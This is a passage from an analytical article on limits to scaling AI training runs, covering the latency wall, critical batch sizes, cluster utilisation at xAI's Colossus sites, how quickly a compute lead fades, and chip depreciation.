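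Each step also has a minimum duration. The data must pass through every layer in turn, forwards and then backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100, however small the tables. They allow about as much again for the network, for a total of 9 microseconds. The largest possible run follows from these numbers:

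| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest step | 4 × 100 layers × 9 µs | 3.6 milliseconds |
| Steps in 90 days | 7.78 million s ÷ 3.6 ms | 2.16 billion |
| Tokens | 2.16 billion × 4 million | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Parameters | tokens ÷ 20 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Compute | 6 × parameters × tokens | 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of chips, so money cannot directly change this limit. Current runs are far slower than the limit allows. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, the 940,000 steps of a run on 15 trillion tokens would take less than an hour. A typical multiplication in Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, took about a millisecond, more than 200 times the floor.

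The wall is a limit on tokens, so developers who train on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends reach it at a lower FLOP count. Meta used about 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 70B. At that ratio, 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens would be enough for a model of only 40 trillion parameters, and the wall would be at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published earlier in 2024, put the wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. That range includes 2 × 10³¹, although the lower figure looks like a disagreement when quoted alone. The inputs are very different, however. Epoch allowed nine months for the run and a batch of 60 million tokens, a size that people have speculated OpenAI used for GPT-4. These two changes alone would raise the wall about 2,000-fold.

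Several pessimistic assumptions cancel this gain. Epoch counted eight multiplications per layer instead of four, each with a delay of about 14 microseconds inside a server, or about 50 when 16 servers exchange data. It also assumed that models become much deeper as they grow. Its example with 700 trillion parameters would have more than 800 layers. The figure of 3 × 10³⁰ is the low end, which includes the delays between servers.

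The same report estimates that developers will have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video to train on by 2030. A Chinchilla-style run at the latency wall would need 8.6 quadrillion, so developers could run out of data before they reach the wall. A run at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need only about 260 trillion.

### How close the largest runs are

The largest site, Colossus 2, has an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, an MFU of 40 per cent and 90 days of uninterrupted training, it could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly half of 10²⁸ or a quarter of 2 × 10²⁸. The calculation is generous because it assigns every chip to one run, although the site has three users. Epoch AI estimates that the second-largest site, Stargate Abilene, has 1.019 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same assumptions.

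Actual runs have been smaller. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only outside estimates are available for models trained in 2026. A contribution to *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for OpenAI's Spud. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026.

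These estimates are inferences from each company's available power. The first assumes that 300 megawatts supplies about 200,000 H100s and that these run at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak for three months. The estimates are plausible, since OpenAI's documented 75,000-chip job had a similar capacity, about 190,000 H100-equivalents, but they are not evidence about any particular run.

| Run | FLOP | Share of 2 × 10²⁸ |
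|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5% |
| Largest 2026 models (forum estimates) | 1–1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5–6.5% |
| All of Stargate Abilene for 90 days | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 16% |
| All of Colossus 2 for 90 days | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 23% |

At an MFU of 40 per cent, a 90-day run needs about 3.2 million H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁸ FLOP and about 6.4 million to reach 2 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI projects that a site in Cedar Rapids will have 3.5 million in November 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million in January 2028. A single site could therefore complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. These dates are close to the companion article's 2024 forecast that developers would reach the limit in about three years.

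The comparison depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so Colossus 2 could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if it trained entirely in 8-bit. But if the chips also exchanged all their data as 8-bit numbers, each link would carry twice as many numbers per second, and the formula would give a limit four times as high.

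The two limits differ greatly in cost. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a rental price of about $3.50 per hour for an H100 in September 2024. At that price and an MFU of 40 per cent, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $49 billion, which the largest companies could pay. A run at the latency wall would cost about $49 trillion even if utilisation stayed at 40 per cent. That is more than 60 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Chips are getting cheaper per operation, but a developer would still run out of money long before it reached the wall.

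### Larger batches

Whether the first limit lies near 10²⁸ FLOP depends mainly on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little direct evidence of this growth rate in 2024. They reasoned that the better a model is, the more text it takes to estimate which changes would improve it, and derived a batch size that grows with the sixth root of compute. A run with a million times as much compute could then use a batch only ten times as large. The number of layers grows at about the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

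Measurements suggest that the critical batch size grows faster than the model assumed. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47, so ten times as many tokens require only about 3.4 times as many steps. When Epoch AI put this relationship into the model, the point where utilisation starts to fall moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

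*Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of tokens. It gives Zhang and colleagues' formula as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens, while Epoch's article gives the coefficient as 17.75. The difference matters little here, because for a run on 260 trillion tokens the two versions give batches of about 136 million and 105 million tokens, both more than 25 times the 4 million in the simple calculation. According to research cited in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the increase comes mostly from training on more tokens, not from making the model larger.

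Some researchers already use the relationship to plan experiments. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calculated the critical batch size for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens and used batches at least 20 per cent smaller.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from small models. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to a model with 302 million parameters, and a Chinchilla-style run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model over 40,000 times as large. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also reports that in the OLMo language models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off as training went on. If it levels off in much longer runs as well, extra tokens will stop making larger batches possible.

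The pattern in these experiments was similar in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so a developer can measure it on a small model with less compute. The researchers then trained the smaller model again and increased the batch size during the run. It needed 43 per cent fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly better result.

The method used to update the weights may also affect the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a different update method on 10.4 billion tokens, with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The loss changed by no more than 0.004, so all these batches were below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of only 0.9 to 1.2 million tokens for a run of that length. The two projects define the critical size differently, but the result suggests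 that developers can raise it.

The most optimistic estimate puts the limit at 3 × 10³³ FLOP. It uses a relationship that DeepSeek published in 2024, in which batch size grows with about the cube root of compute. However, DeepSeek was looking for the batch size that gives the best model, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) treats as distinct from the critical batch size. DeepSeek also trained many of its models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call the estimate rather optimistic.

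The strongest argument against a ceiling is that training runs could use larger batches. Based on the measurements so far, the limit is more likely to be well above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP than below it, though nobody has published a test near that scale.

### Fewer layers and more experts

A developer could also build wider models with fewer layers. Each layer adds to the minimum time a training step takes, while wider layers let more chips work in parallel. Both limits are inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers, so halving the number of layers quadruples them.

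Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how deep a large model needs to be. They estimated that the number of layers grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, based on the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Hoffmann and colleagues had not tested whether this scaling was the best choice. If developers could keep models at 100 layers while batches grew at the assumed rate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's general formula would put the latency wall at about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

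Some evidence suggests that large models have more layers than they need. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models and performance fell only slightly. But removing layers after training is different from training without them, and Epoch does not count on models being trained with fewer layers.

Mixture-of-experts models have a less certain effect. They make communication harder to hide, as the example of Gherghescu and colleagues shows, but they may also tolerate larger batches, because each expert processes only part of the text. In the formula, a model that sends each token to one of E experts gains only if the batch can grow faster than the square root of E. The simulation assumes that the batch grows at exactly that rate and that each token goes to a single expert. Many real models use several experts per token, which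 adds traffic.

### Larger scale-up networks and lower latency

The simulation also tested hypothetical versions of the H100 cluster. The table gives the run size at which MFU falls below 80 per cent of a single chip's level.

| Change to the cluster | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
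| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Delays ten times shorter, unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

Hardware has moved some way towards the third row since 2024. The paper assumed that fast links join only eight chips, but NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks join 72 and Google's TPU 8t pods join 9,600. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Huawei system that connects 384 chips in one flat network. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) reports that Huawei has also announced a cluster of 64 pods with hundreds of thousands of chips in total, or thousands per pod.

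The assumption of eight-chip servers is therefore out of date, so the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP no longer applies to anyone buying new hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph already calculated that when fast links join many H100 servers into what NVIDIA calls a SuperPOD, latency replaces bandwidth as the bottleneck and limits efficient training to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is a ninth of the latency wall, because the schedule that keeps all the chips busy takes longer per step than the fastest possible schedule.

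The same appears to be true of Rubin. If a rack is treated as a single server, NVIDIA's published 16-bit speed and bandwidths give a τ of two to three microseconds, which is less than the 9 microseconds of unavoidable delay. The simple calculation would again put the limit near 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The simulation's estimate of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which assumes NVLink speed between all chips, is a more cautious guide.

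Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since NVIDIA released the V100 in 2017, according to Epoch's companion article. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction may be the most developers can get without a major change in technology, because latency would then be only a few times that of a chip reading its own memory. A reduction of that size would raise the latency wall a hundredfold.

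Very large scale-up networks can even make delays longer, because data can take many hops to cross a pod like Google's. The software that exchanges data between servers often uses a tree, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers. Direct links between all servers would avoid this but make the network more complex. Synchronising the chips only rarely would avoid many of the delays, but it changes how the model learns.

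### Longer runs

A developer with too few chips can train for longer. Both limits grow with the square of the duration, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month run before utilisation fell. On H100s, that would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. All of Colossus 2 would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, less than a tenth of that.

The drawback is that a long run ties the developer to old chips and old methods. Epoch AI estimates that the best training methods need about a third as much compute each year for the same result, and that chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and lasts t years. A longer run does more arithmetic, in proportion to t, but it starts earlier, when each dollar bought less. Its value is then proportional to

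t × e^(−gt)

where g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4. This is highest when t = 1/g, or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's estimate of 8.6 months. With the uncertainty in both trends, the range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The calculation assumes that developers cannot switch to better methods during a run. Epoch thinks they can add new chips partway through, which would make longer runs somewhat more attractive.

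Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips to each run faster to maintain the same growth in compute.

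## The case that running a large cluster well is harder than paying for it

A developer can buy chips within months, but it takes years to develop the software that spreads a model over them and to build a staff with experience of very large networks. If this is right, two companies that spend the same amount on chips can get very different amounts of useful computation from them.

Engineers running a large cluster have to decide which chips share a layer of the model and time each exchange of data so that it overlaps with computation. They also have to tune the software for each type of chip, supply text fast enough, and find the one slow machine among thousands. When they get any of this wrong, chips sit idle, and adding chips doesn't help. Patel and Nishball warned of this in 2024, and the main evidence since then comes from xAI, which built its clusters faster than anyone else and then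 had trouble using them.

### The xAI memo

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. That spring Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, sent staff a memo about a reorganisation. According to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, he called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months.

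The Information then reported, in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, that xAI's MFU had been about 11 per cent in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival firm said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40 per cent, but that 11 per cent was appallingly low. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, adds that xAI was aiming for 50 per cent, but gives no date.

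The table shows what these percentages would mean for 500,000 identical chips.

| MFU | Useful arithmetic, in chips at peak rate | Chips a rival at 40% would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 55,000 | 137,500 |
| 40% | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 625,000 |

A rival running at 40 per cent could therefore do the same useful arithmetic with little more than a quarter as many chips. If xAI had stayed at 11 per cent, it would have needed 1.8 million chips to match 500,000 at 40 per cent.

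MFU measures how much of the chips' arithmetic capacity is used, not how many chips are switched on, so Mujtaba misreads the figure by interpreting it as about 60,000 GPUs in use and the rest unused. A chip at 11 per cent MFU can run a job all day and spend most of that time waiting for data.

### Which chips the figure covers

Some press accounts apply the 11 per cent figure to Colossus 1 alone. In Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that 89 per cent of that cluster's theoretical computing power was going to waste. But Colossus 1 had about 220,000 GPUs, while The Information, whose source had seen the data, refers to about 500,000.

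The larger number is consistent with the two Memphis sites combined. Epoch AI estimates that by April 2026 Colossus 2 had the power and cooling for two blocks of 110,000 chips, which would bring the total to about 440,000. The 11 per cent therefore probably applies to xAI's whole fleet in spring 2026. It is weak evidence about today's fleet, which is much larger. Figures from Morales imply that the company already had about 780,000 GPUs in September.

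It is less clear whether the figure includes idle chips. MFU normally describes a job while it is running. But The Information discusses the figure alongside the "bursty" way researchers work, using chips heavily and then less while they study the results. That suggests an average that includes idle time. Nicolls's complaint about training performance suggests instead that the figure covers only running jobs.

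The meaning of xAI's 11 per cent average depends on whether it counts idle chips. If it does, and the jobs ran at a respectable 40 per cent MFU, only about 27 per cent of the fleet was training at any moment, which would be mainly a failure to plan and schedule work. Several moderate losses could also produce about 11 per cent, for example if 70 per cent of the chips had training work assigned to them, those jobs ran 80 per cent of the time, and MFU while they ran was 20 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the average excludes idle chips, the jobs themselves were running very badly, which would be a failure of engineering. Both are failures of operation, but the average can be compared directly with the MFU that other companies publish only if it excludes idle chips.

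The 11 per cent figure is also uncertain because it depends on the number format. If xAI measured its MFU against the chips' 8-bit peak, 11 per cent would correspond to about 22 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which most developers measure against.

### What other developers have achieved

*PaLM* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022), Google's paper on a language model of 540 billion parameters, introduced MFU as a measure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives figures for the largest Llama 3 model, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's V3 model. *MegaScale* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

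| Developer | Chips | MFU | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | One training run |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 8,192 H100 | 43% | One stage of a run, against the 16-bit peak |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | 41% | The same model on twice as many chips |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | 38% | A later stage with much longer texts |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | Training of a 175-billion-parameter model |
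| DeepSeek, V3 | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% | Training of one model, against the 16-bit peak |
| xAI | about 500,000 GPUs | about 11% | Probably the whole fleet; method unknown |

Even these figures are not fully comparable. DeepSeek's result is 39 per cent when it counts only the attention the model needs, in which each token draws on earlier tokens, and 44 per cent when it also counts attention to later tokens. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so comparing it with the 16-bit peak makes the result look better. Google left out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, and including them would raise its figure to 58 per cent.

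Mujtaba compares xAI's rate with 43 per cent for Meta and 46 per cent for Google, which he describes as fleet-wide rates. He gives no source, but the numbers match those for Llama 3 and PaLM, which each cover a single training run. Neither company has published a figure for all its chips, including those that are idle or running small experiments. Such a figure would be lower, so the gap between xAI and its rivals may be smaller than reported.

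Cluster size alone is a poor explanation for xAI's low utilisation, although its jobs may have been much larger than the published runs, which used at most 16,384 chips. Meta's utilisation fell by only two percentage points when it doubled the number of chips, and in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's idealised model, communication causes no serious loss below about 2.4 million H100s. If xAI's jobs really ran at 11 per cent utilisation, most of the loss came from something other than the physical limits on data movement.

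### The trouble with Colossus 1

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A month later, Ludlow (2026) gave a technical explanation in Bloomberg, in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, citing people familiar with the matter. xAI had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses together, but it ran into latency problems when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to the other two, which were more than ten miles away. Colossus 1 had ageing network equipment and several generations of chips, while the other two campuses were more uniform. SpaceX decided that the site would be worth more to a tenant.

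Ten miles of distance adds little delay by itself. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel that far through glass fibre, which is half as long as the exchange among eight GPUs described earlier and a tiny fraction of a training step. Old switches or links with too little bandwidth can add far longer delays.

The network was less than two years old, but chips had improved quickly in that time. Lockwood gives its link speed as 400 Gb/s per GPU, half that of newer clusters. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips, the gradient exchange would take 0.70 seconds over such a link. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 0.72 seconds for the backward pass, so the exchange finishes just before the pass does. A chip two and a half times as fast finishes the pass in 0.29 seconds and then waits 0.41 seconds for the network. Its training steps take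 almost twice as long as they would without the wait.

Lockwood also mentions rumours that xAI did not design the original cluster's four halls, each with 25,000 GPUs, to run as a single system. But in 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis called Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster in operation, excluding Google's. xAI has not published the size of its largest job there, so the question remains open.

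### How much mixed hardware costs

Colossus 1 had a mix of chips partly because xAI built it fast. Fortune (2024) reported that when the cluster opened, Musk was already planning an expansion including 50,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware, citing the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, gives the later mix as 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, and explains that xAI installed whatever it could get.

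In synchronous training, faster chips have to wait for slower ones if each chip gets the same amount of work. H200s have more memory than H100s but the same peak arithmetic rate, so the two work together fairly well. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as either. Colossus 1 would have the capacity of 250,000 H100s (200,000 + 20,000 × 2.5), but with equal shares it would work like 220,000. That 12 per cent loss would lower an MFU of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent, so mixed chips within Colossus 1 can't explain an MFU of 11 per cent on their own.

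Combining the site with Colossus 2 would cost much more. In April 2026, Colossus 2 had about 220,000 chips with the computing capacity of 556,000 H100s.

| Chips in one job, April 2026 | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Effective capacity with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 alone | 250,000 | 220,000 |
| Colossus 2 alone | 556,000 | 556,000 |
| Both together | 806,000 | 440,000 |

If every chip got an equal share of the batch, adding 220,000 chips to a Colossus 2 job would make the job slower. Engineers can avoid this by giving each H100 a smaller share, so that all the chips finish at about the same time. They then have to measure each type of chip, adjust the shares and make sure the slower chips don't run out of memory. The hardware and software explanations therefore overlap, because mixed hardware causes more trouble for a company whose software assumes that all chips are the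 same.

### Why xAI gave up the site

Musk has given a simpler reason for the deal. In Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he says he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), supports this by describing the company's Grok 5 model as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". But Musk's statement doesn't contradict Bloomberg's account, because a company that couldn't make three sites work together would also have moved its training to the newest one.

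Weak demand for Grok, xAI's chatbot, is another possible reason. *Puck*'s *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggests that Musk leased out computing capacity he didn't need because Grok was used far less than its rivals. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Grok downloads fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. It denies that xAI had surplus capacity, but Ludlow reports that xAI was not fully using the site, and the fall in downloads makes a surplus more likely.

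There were also financial reasons. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic urgently needed capacity. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks both played a part, along with an advantage in building data centres.

The network and the mix of chips explain why xAI left Colossus 1 out of its largest training runs, but not why it gave up the whole site. A cluster that is poor at synchronous training can still answer users' questions or run thousands of small experiments. Weak demand and the rent Anthropic offered are better explanations for giving up the site. If the low MFU figure describes running jobs, immature software is the most likely main cause, since mixed chips lower MFU too little to account for it and distance affects only jobs that span several sites.

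### Whether a company can buy the skill

An obvious objection is that money can also buy skill. A developer can hire experienced engineers, rent from a company that already runs large clusters well, or learn from its own mistakes and build a better cluster. xAI has had enough money to try much of this.

By May 2026 every xAI co-founder except Musk had left, according to Wayt (2026) in *SpaceX and xAI*. The new head of pretraining had worked at Facebook and the start-up Thinking Machines, and a SpaceX software director took over the computing infrastructure. In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. That is considerably more than Colossus 2 had cost by then, although SpaceX also acquired a successful product.

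The results have been slow to appear. Musk told Cursor's staff in August that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, and in November he was still pressing engineers about their use of chips. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, reports that some engineers had to justify their GPU use every week and that Musk warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) adds that he wanted staff to focus more on revenue per GPU than on technical benchmarks. Such rules may reduce idle time, but they do little to make a slow training job faster. xAI is also an unusually hard test of hiring, because it lost its founders and merged with another company in the same few months.

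Outside help is more useful for building and running a cluster than for dividing a model among its chips. NVIDIA helped xAI build Colossus 1, and Lockwood notes that training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived. OpenAI and its partners have published their network design, so any buyer can use some of what they learned. A developer that rents a well-run cluster avoids many problems with power, cooling and cabling. It still has to decide how to divide its own model among the chips, and the cluster's owner can do little if it chooses badly.

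Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 isn't evidence of whether a more experienced developer could have trained well there. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic leased the site mainly for inference, or running finished models for users. For that work, each group of chips can answer its own requests without waiting for the rest of the cluster, so the mix of chips and the slow links between sites matter little.

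Colossus 2 is xAI's attempt to start again. The site combines GB200s and GB300s, which belong to the same generation and have similar capacity, so neither should hold the other back much. Tom's Hardware, which incorrectly describes the chips as identical, writes that the site's utilisation could in theory exceed that of Meta and Google. Epoch estimates that the site had cost $18.6 billion by April 2026, an amount few developers could spend on a second attempt.

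The second site also had problems. SpaceX says it brought the first two clusters there online at roughly a quarter of the usual cost, but Wayt and Pau report in *xAI's Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* that its fast, cheap construction caused reliability problems. SpaceX later replaced several leaders of its data centre team after civil engineering concerns, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*.

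SpaceX has not published an MFU for Colossus 2, but the memo implies a rough upper limit for spring 2026. At that time, Colossus 2 had about 69 per cent of the two sites' combined capacity (556,000 of 806,000 H100-equivalents). If 11 per cent was the average for both sites, including idle chips, Colossus 2 as a whole can't have been above 16 per cent, even if Colossus 1 did no useful training. Some of Colossus 2's chips had only just arrived, so this may have been a temporary low. Still, it suggests that uniform hardware did not immediately solve the problem.

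xAI may have improved a great deal since then. How much it has improved determines whether having the largest site gives it a lead. Colossus 2 now has about 45 per cent more capacity than Stargate Abilene. If each site worked on a single run and Abilene reached an MFU of 40 per cent, Colossus 2 would need at least 28 per cent to do more useful arithmetic.

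## The case that a purchased lead fades

A developer that runs its clusters well may still lose its lead quickly. Suppliers sell to almost any customer who can pay, so a rival can order the same chips a few months later. By then, newer chips do the same work for less money, and better training methods need less compute for the same result. Companies have also published network designs and recovery methods that help newcomers run large clusters.

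Even direct competitors rent computing capacity to each other, so a company can sometimes use the chips that gave a rival its lead. Google, which trains its own Gemini models, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Anthropic rents chips from Google. Anthropic also pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

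### How many months a lead is worth

Suppose a leader has k times as much compute as a rival, and the rival's compute grows g-fold each year. After t years the rival has gᵗ times its original amount. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = k, which gives

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, a twofold lead equals ln(2)/ln(4.5) = 0.46 years of growth, or about five and a half months.

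How quickly a purchased lead fades depends on which growth rate applies to the rival. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates growth in the capacity of newly sold chips, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth in the total stock.

| What grows | Growth per year | Value of a twofold lead | Value of a fourfold lead |
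|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| World's total stock of AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 14 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023–2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | about 5-fold | 5 months | 10 months |

Epoch AI reports that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, which raises the long-run average growth rate of the total stock of compute. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the stock will slow towards the same rate. But forecasts have underestimated growth. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

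The formula gives the time the rival needs to reach the leader's *present* level. The leader will usually have grown in the meantime. If both grow fourfold a year, a twofold lead stays twofold, and the rival remains six months behind indefinitely. It draws level only if it grows faster, and then the time to parity is

t = ln(k) / ln(rival's growth ÷ leader's growth)

If a rival starts with half the leader's compute and grows fourfold a year while the leader grows threefold, it would pass the leader's present level after six months but catch up only after 2.4 years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, have been increasing their spending on compute at these rates.

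The leader has to keep spending more to hold its position. Even with the 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, a company that buys 2.5 times as much capacity each year must increase its spending about 1.85-fold annually. That is close to the 70 per cent annual growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending. If the leader spends $100 billion this year and its rival spends $50 billion, and both expand at that 1.85-fold rate, their annual spending will reach about $343 billion and $171 billion in two years, with the ratio between them unchanged.

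### Newer chips and cheaper matches

A chip does as much arithmetic in its fourth year as in its first, but it makes up a smaller share of the world's total. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, a company that had 10 per cent of it and stopped buying would have 3 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after two. Buyers also move to newer chips quickly. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

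A rival that waits also pays less. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.25 to 1.47. Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026. At the central rate, matching its capacity would cost about $26.5 billion one year later and $19.6 billion two years later.

Newer chips also do more computation per watt. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI converted that capacity into H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably used.

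| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 670 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,700,000 | 890 |

The improvement is about 34 per cent a year, although the power figures are heavily rounded and the calculation uses peak speeds. Power costs little. The earlier estimate of $123.9 million a year for 100,000 H100s is about 14 cents per chip-hour, so an owner can run old chips profitably for years. The improvement matters most at sites that cannot get more electricity, because every old chip there uses power that a newer one could use to do more work.

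### How long a chip keeps its value

Companies depreciate chips, spreading the cost of each over its expected useful life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. If equipment makes up about 65 per cent of the cost of Colossus 2, the yearly charge for that equipment would be about $3.9 billion over six years or $7.8 billion over three. The choice of lifespan affects reported profits, and therefore how willing investors are to fund the next cluster.

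Large technology companies lengthened the useful lives they assumed for their servers between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers while Meta extended its estimate further, according to the National Law Review. The investor Michael Burry argued that the true economic life is only two to three years, while companies assume four to six. He said large cloud providers would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. NVIDIA replied that customers base the longer lives on how chips perform in use.

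The two sides often mean different things by the life of a chip. Physically, chips last well beyond six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 at eight. But Zeoli also thinks a chip earns much more in its early years, which ordinary depreciation schedules don't reflect. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst named Brightman considers a chip economically obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. By that test, Brightman thinks AI hardware becomes obsolete much sooner than the five or six years assumed in company accounts.

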